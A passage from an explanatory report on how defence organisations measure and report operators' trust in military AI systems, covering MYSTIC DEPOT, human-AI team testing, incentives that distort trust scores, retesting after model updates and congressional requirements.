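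The signatories are critics of the cuts, and neither they nor GAO claims that trust measurement was going well beforehand. Measuring trust is an optional part of an operational test, and overloaded staff tend to drop optional work first, though the office could in principle do better with fewer people if it concentrated on the systems that matter most.

### British and European policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence has made more of its approach binding. The first part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. The publication covers systems from planning to use and applies the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which is that relevant people must "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. The word "dependable" describes the system, whereas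 the American phrase "warfighter trust" partly describes the soldier's state of mind.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on military equipment, also concentrates on the system. Its *Toolkits and Frameworks* sets out a ten-step process for establishing that an AI-based system is trustworthy, from first principles through goal-orientated research and proof of principle to systems development. Working in stages gives developers an early chance to abandon an untrustworthy system. However, the agency cannot order national armed forces to follow the process, and a certificate that a system deserves trust doesn't show whether the soldiers who receive it will trust it for the right tasks.

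An army could combine the two approaches by using a staged process like the European one to gather evidence about the system and, before the last stage, testing whether operators' expectations match that evidence.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

The Pentagon's latest large effort to evaluate AI concerns what people and machines achieve together. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that puts any model through the same tests and scores the results the same way. The two organisations also asked for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Companies had until 24 March to reply.

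DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* reports that the specification requires the harness to work on unclassified, classified and physically isolated networks, and to evaluate new models automatically as they arrive. The harness must also simulate weak or broken communications repeatably and attack each model with hostile prompts. The benchmarks must come with a method for "gaming resistance", so that a supplier cannot tune its model to the test. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that the harness must not favour any supplier and that its results must be easy for decision-makers to understand.

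Human experts would assess "human workload, usability, and mission performance" for people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. The question in the solicitation is whether teams achieve better results than people or AI could alone, and Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by the same standard. The three measures do not include trust, which was the whole subject of the Chief Digital and AI Office's earlier open call.

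The vehicle classifier from earlier illustrates the three-way comparison. Operators alone are right 75 per cent of the time, and the AI alone is right 81 per cent of the time. Operators who rely on the AI in a random 70 per cent of cases are right 79.2 per cent of the time. A test that compared the team only with unaided operators would show an improvement of about four points. Adding the AI-only result shows that the team does slightly worse than the AI would alone. For a weapon, testers can run the AI-only trial in simulation. A poor team score would justify better training or a better display, but not removing the person, because the directive still requires human judgment over the use of force.

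Such comparisons are overdue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* notes that few proper benchmarking studies exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Defense Department run its own tests instead of leaving them to suppliers, keep testing after purchase and develop measures for human-AI teams.

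### Could team performance replace trust?

If testers can measure how well a crew and its AI do the job, they may not need to know how the crew feels about the AI. Commanders want enemy vehicles found and friendly ones left alone, and trust matters to them only because it affects those results. Scoring the team's performance also avoids disputes over what trust is and whether a questionnaire captures it, and soldiers cannot raise the score just by giving the answers their commander wants. A team test also fills a gap identified by Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*. They point out that testing has focused on the technical artefact and neglected how it fits with its operators, which may affect performance.

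The armed forces already hold events that suit such tests. In April 2025, air battle managers spent two weeks in Las Vegas on an Air Force experiment in human-machine teaming, TWZ reported.

A team score cannot predict how a crew will behave in conditions that the test left out. Suppose that two crews use the vehicle classifier on a clear day, accept every label, and each score 90 per cent. Testers then ask what each crew would do in smoke. The first says it would still accept the labels, and the second says it would identify vehicles by eye. If both did as they said, the first would score 60 per cent in smoke and the second 75. Their clear-day scores were identical, so the testers learned of the difference only by asking the crews what they expected to do.

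Testers should use smoke in team tests whenever they can, but planners cannot stage every condition, and asking a question about trust takes only a minute. The answers are weak evidence on their own, since Ranes and colleagues found that what aviators said about trust did not predict how much they used the automation. They are useful for showing testers what to investigate next.

Team scores also do not show why a team performed as it did. A team that does worse than its AI may be rejecting good advice, in which case operators need more confidence in the AI, or its display may be showing the advice too late. Measures such as RAIR and RSR help distinguish some of these causes, and asking operators about their trust helps distinguish others.

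Detecting small differences in accuracy can also be too expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between an AI that is right 81 per cent of the time and a team that is right 85.5 per cent of the time, testers would need nearly 1,100 independent decisions from each. Testing both on the same images would reduce that number. Image labels are cheap enough to collect on this scale, but no army can afford that many trials if each one is a platoon attack.

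Where tasks are frequent and the right answers are known, as in labelling images, team performance should count for more than any trust score in deciding whether to buy a system. Where tests are few or conditions will change, trust measures are still useful for diagnosing problems and warning of them early. In either case, a crew's trust should not substitute for good results.

### When a trust score becomes a target

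A trust measure may stop working once money depends on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative when people have a reason to push it in one direction. Suppliers have such a reason, as Razin and Alexander's example of Tesla illustrated.

Suppose a contract pays a bonus when operators' average trust reaches 5.5 out of 7. The supplier could earn it by making the system more reliable, but it could do so more cheaply by holding demonstrations only in good weather, surveying the unit that likes the product best, or removing the on-screen warnings that appear when the model's confidence is low. Removing the warnings would probably raise trust, because frequent warnings make a system seem less capable, but it would also deprive operators of a cue they need.

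Paying suppliers for calibration instead of trust would help, but a supplier could exploit that too. The classifier described earlier is right 90 per cent of the time in clear conditions, which make up 70 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of the time in fog or smoke. Suppose operators first expect it to be right 80 per cent of the time in both conditions, then raise that to 90 per cent after a persuasive briefing.

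| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Average expectation | 80% | 90% |
| Error in clear conditions | 10 points too low | None |
| Error in fog or smoke | 20 points too high | 30 points too high |
| Average error, weighted by how common each condition is | 13 points | 9 points |

The average error has fallen, so the supplier would receive any bonus tied to calibration. But operators have learned nothing about how the system performs in fog, and they are now more likely to accept wrong labels there.

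Programme offices have similar incentives. Under the 2026 strategy, the department is to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Hegseth also ordered a funding review for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Good measures of mission impact would discourage offices from promoting a bad system. But logins are much easier to count than effects on a mission, and an office that wants to keep its funding has a strong incentive to encourage use before it has evidence that the system should be used.

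It would be safer to write requirements about the system into contracts and keep trust scores for diagnosis. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) offers a checklist for this. Programme offices break a broad requirement into "user stories", which are short accounts of what a user needs the software to do. The checklist is for assessing how rigorous those stories are and how far they would make the system more trustworthy. A supplier could still write superficial user stories, but testers could check what it promised without asking anyone how confident they feel.

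### Reporting trust beside reliability

The most useful safeguard is to report what operators expect of a system beside what it does, for each condition. Imagine that operators estimate how many of 100 flights a drone would finish without leaving its route, and testers then fly it:

| Condition | Operators' average estimate | Flights that stayed on route | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
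| Clear day | 91 | 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| Night, under jamming | 85 | 31 of 50 | 48–74% |
| Dense woodland | 60 | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| Clear day, after a software update | 91 | None flown | Unknown |

Operators trust the drone far too much under jamming and too little in woodland. A commander who knew this could restrict the drone's authority on jammed routes and hold a training day in woodland. Reporting only the average over the three tested conditions would hide both problems and make the operators' trust look almost perfectly calibrated, because they expect about 79 per cent and the drone achieves about 81. Leaving out the last row would hide the fact that nobody knows whether the operators' confidence still holds.

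The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, included so that readers don't conclude too much from a small test. If operators had expected a 70 per cent success rate under jamming, 31 successes in 50 flights would not have shown that they were wrong.

People who do not profit from the result should collect both sets of figures. They should also choose the test conditions and keep some secret until the test. MYSTIC DEPOT requires benchmarks to resist gaming, which implies the same precautions for them. If a supplier trains the operators, testers could survey them again a few weeks later, when the effect of a good presentation has had time to fade.

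### Repeating tests after updates

A trust measure needs an expiry date because developers keep changing the systems. Under the strategy's 30-day rule for new models, a full test with soldiers after every update is unrealistic. A test harness could run the machine's part of the test after each update and show testers when they need to repeat the test with soldiers.

Overall accuracy is a poor trigger for retesting trust after a model update. Suppose an old model and a new one each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, but only 20 of their 100 mistakes are the same. Accuracy is unchanged, but the update has fixed 80 mistakes and introduced 80 others. Operators who had learned the old model's weaknesses would mostly be watching for the wrong errors. Testers should therefore compare the two models' mistakes. If the new ones fall in a category that operators do not expect, such as farm machinery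 labelled as launchers, testers could brief the operators, quiz them on the new weakness and repeat a short team trial.

Until then, the new version could start with less authority than the old one had, in line with MITRE's proposal to relax limits as evidence builds up. Units also need a way to go back to the previous version, because undoing a recent update is a much easier decision than giving up the tool.

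The main difficulty is speed, because a team that receives a new model every month may never finish collecting evidence on one before the next arrives. The department could skip some releases for high-risk uses such as targeting and accept them sooner for drafting emails. However, the strategy makes the 30-day cadence a primary criterion for buying models, without distinguishing between high-risk and low-risk uses.

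### What Congress has required

Because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, much depends on what Congress has written into law. Recent defence authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy, contain several relevant provisions:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The department can still weaken the directive, but not quietly.
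- The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.
- The act for 2026 tells the secretary to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including procedures for testing them.
- Section 904 of the 2026 act requires the secretary to request enough money for the operational test office to do its legal duties, including money for outside research support. The Office of Senator Warren and the other signatories argue that the department is not meeting this requirement.

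A Senate committee report on the 2025 bill also prompted GAO's review of responsible AI. GAO recommended that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier AI recommendations, which suggests that requests alone have not been enough. In its audit of the test office, GAO also asked whether oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes needs explicit requirements.

None of these provisions requires anyone to measure whether operators trust a system, but Plummer's proposed assessment would. If Congress adopted it with a legal pass mark for trust, suppliers and programme offices would have a strong reason to raise the score. A safer law would require the department to report operators' expectations alongside measured performance for each condition, both before fielding and after major updates. It would leave the fielding decision to people who must explain it.
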